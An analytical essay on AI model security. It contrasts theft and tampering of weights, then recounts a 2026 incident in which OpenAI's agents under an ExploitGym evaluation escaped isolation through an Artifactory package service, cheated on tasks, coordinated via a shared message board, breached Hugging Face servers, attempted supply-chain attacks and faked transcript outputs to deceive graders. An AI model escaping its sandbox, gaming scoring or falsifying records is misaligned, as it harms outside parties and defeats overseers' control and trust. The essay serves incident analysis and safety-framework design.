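Stealing a model's weights requires only read access and leaves the originals unchanged. Tampering with them requires write access, and the developer then serves the altered model to its own customers.

Some protections work only against theft, such as a limit on how fast data can leave the developer's network. If a model has a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, and the limit is one megabyte a second, copying the weights out would take more than 11 days, which leaves time for someone to notice. The limit wouldn't stop an intruder from sending in a 50-megabyte file that alters the model, because that attack doesn't require moving much data out.

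Tampering with finished weights is easier to detect than theft. The developer can record a hash of the weights when training ends and check it whenever a server loads them, which exposes any later change. This check can't detect theft, because copying the weights doesn't change their hash. It also can't detect changes made before the hash was computed, such as those caused by poisoned training data.

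Developers have mostly described their security measures as protection against theft. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced its recommended security levels to show where the strongest efforts to "curb exfiltration risk" were needed. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic proposed requiring several people to authorise access to weights, also to reduce the risk of theft. This would hinder tampering as well, because nobody can alter a file without access to it.

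Insiders are the hardest case for both dangers. In May 2025, Anthropic changed which attackers its security standard for ASL-3, one of its levels of protection, was meant to stop. It excluded "sophisticated insiders" and insiders working for a state, where before it had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The new exclusion would probably have covered an employee who behaved like Jia Tan.

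### The package service that OpenAI relied on

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of an unreleased research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access and was supposed to have no contact with the others.

The agents could reach one shared service, Artifactory, which OpenAI ran to let the agents install software packages. Artifactory could reach the internet to fetch those packages. It was a trusted component in the strict sense, because the agents' isolation depended on it.

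The isolation failed when agents exploited flaws in Artifactory. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service by 13 July. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server processes and downloaded four private code repositories.

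Most of the agents had already got the answers to their tasks by cheating. They believed the scoring software would also check how they got the answers, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

Faulty test tasks contributed too. Before the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board were among those 198. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's makers that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way. Nobody had planted these faults, but OpenAI had relied on the tasks being possible.

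The agents also attempted supply-chain attacks. On 9 July one agent got Artifactory to store a software environment that the agent controlled under the name of a trusted environment from a related test. Any machine that requested the trusted environment could then have received the agent's version, much as SolarWinds' compiler received SUNSPOT's version of a source file. OpenAI found no evidence that any machine had run it. On 13 July agents altered one of Hugging Face's private source repositories and proposed the change for inclusion, but the proposal was closed without being merged.

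### Warnings before July

In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using Artifactory to do both, and the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after heavy agent activity crashed Artifactory, responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They fixed the flaws they knew of and the tests resumed on 7 July, but agents reached the internet again the next day.

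OpenAI linked the attack to its agents only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. The investigation that found the link began with an alert about agents attacking OpenAI's own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed chances, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes the same point in its title. This reading seems fair, because although the flaw that agents used after 7 July was new, their use of Artifactory to get out was not. As at SolarWinds in 2020, staff had investigated earlier signs without recognising what they meant. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not yet understand the significance of the message board.

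### Can the logs be trusted?

Some agents tried to falsify the record of their own actions to deceive the scoring software. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained commands or outputs that an agent had faked. All the examples it noticed were small tests, but METR could not rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, reports that no attempt it observed had affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, unless those graders and monitors use different records from the transcripts METR received.

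METR's own investigation depended on a suspect component. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many millions of tokens long, and only six days at OpenAI's offices, so it used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read most of the material. METR noticed no lies from the model but acknowledged that it might not have detected them. An engineer who checks a compiler with a disassembler built by that compiler has a similar problem. A model from another developer could have helped, but METR would have needed OpenAI's consent to share confidential transcripts with a competitor's model.

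### The rules OpenAI changed

OpenAI removed Artifactory from the affected research environment and announced new rules in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and its technical report:

- **Isolation.** High-risk code must run in a virtual machine behind two separate layers of network controls. High-risk work may not reach the internet directly or through another service, apart from a restricted cache.
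- **Monitoring.** Software must monitor the reasoning that models write out before they act. This applies to all training by trial and error and all tests in which models use tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For models of Astra's class, it applies to all other use with tools as well.
- **Stopping.** After the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.
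- **Predecessors.** OpenAI will test models for misalignment throughout development, including models it never releases but uses to teach others. It will also filter AI-written training data more strictly.

The isolation rule addresses the mistake most directly, because OpenAI had blocked the agents' own internet access but left them a service that was connected to the internet. The incident also clearly supports the rule on predecessors. The research model had trained while it could exploit Artifactory's flaws, and some training runs had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover whether that model could have influenced later products, for example by writing training data. OpenAI says it stopped all work with the model and its derivatives in July.

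The monitoring rule is harder to judge. OpenAI had such monitors before July but did not run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident, so this doesn't show how well they would do against an unfamiliar attack. The monitors also rely on models writing down what they intend. METR found that the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while falsifying their actions. A model that disguised both would be much harder to catch.

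### Should frameworks name compromised components as a risk?

The main argument for naming compromised components in safety frameworks is that a named risk gets a test, someone responsible for it and a published result. Anthropic's sabotage reports show that this can work even when a threshold is hard to apply. A developer could publish a similar report on how it checked a model's training data, tools and weights.

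Critics can reply that compromised components do not fit frameworks that base safeguards on what a model can do. A weak model can have a backdoor as easily as a strong one, and tests may not find it. Adding a heading for compromised components could also change little in practice. When GAO audited federal agencies in 2020, most were not following supply-chain guidance.

Those critics prefer general security standards and outside audits. SLSA and NIST's guidance already cover build systems and dependencies, and AI developers use many of the same packages as everyone else. Outside auditors also have less reason than the developer to excuse a failure. The analysis of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises the company for still relying on its own judgement with "limited external accountability". Anthropic has moved slightly towards outside review. Since April 2026, the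 trust that helps oversee it has been able to request an external review of its Risk Reports.

METR has called for independent investigations after serious incidents. According to The Decoder, investigators would try to trace the misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take months.

The strongest argument against relying on ordinary standards is that they were written for software that does not attack the system it runs on. A package service with restricted access and regular patches would have satisfied many auditors in June 2026. Security specialists consulted by IANS say that OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt. An audit can also cover only what the company agrees to show. OpenAI chose the dates METR could investigate, excluded the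 effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation, and could remove confidential information from the published report. METR still received far more information than a typical auditor would, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and OpenAI supplied more data when METR pointed out gaps.

The objections to naming compromised components are strongest against giving them their own threshold. They are much weaker against the simpler requirement that developers state, beside each test result, which parts it relied on and who checked them. Outside auditors could then examine those parts. For ExploitGym, the statement would have included the assumption that agents could not reach the internet through Artifactory. An OpenAI team had seen evidence against that assumption in late May, six weeks before the attack.
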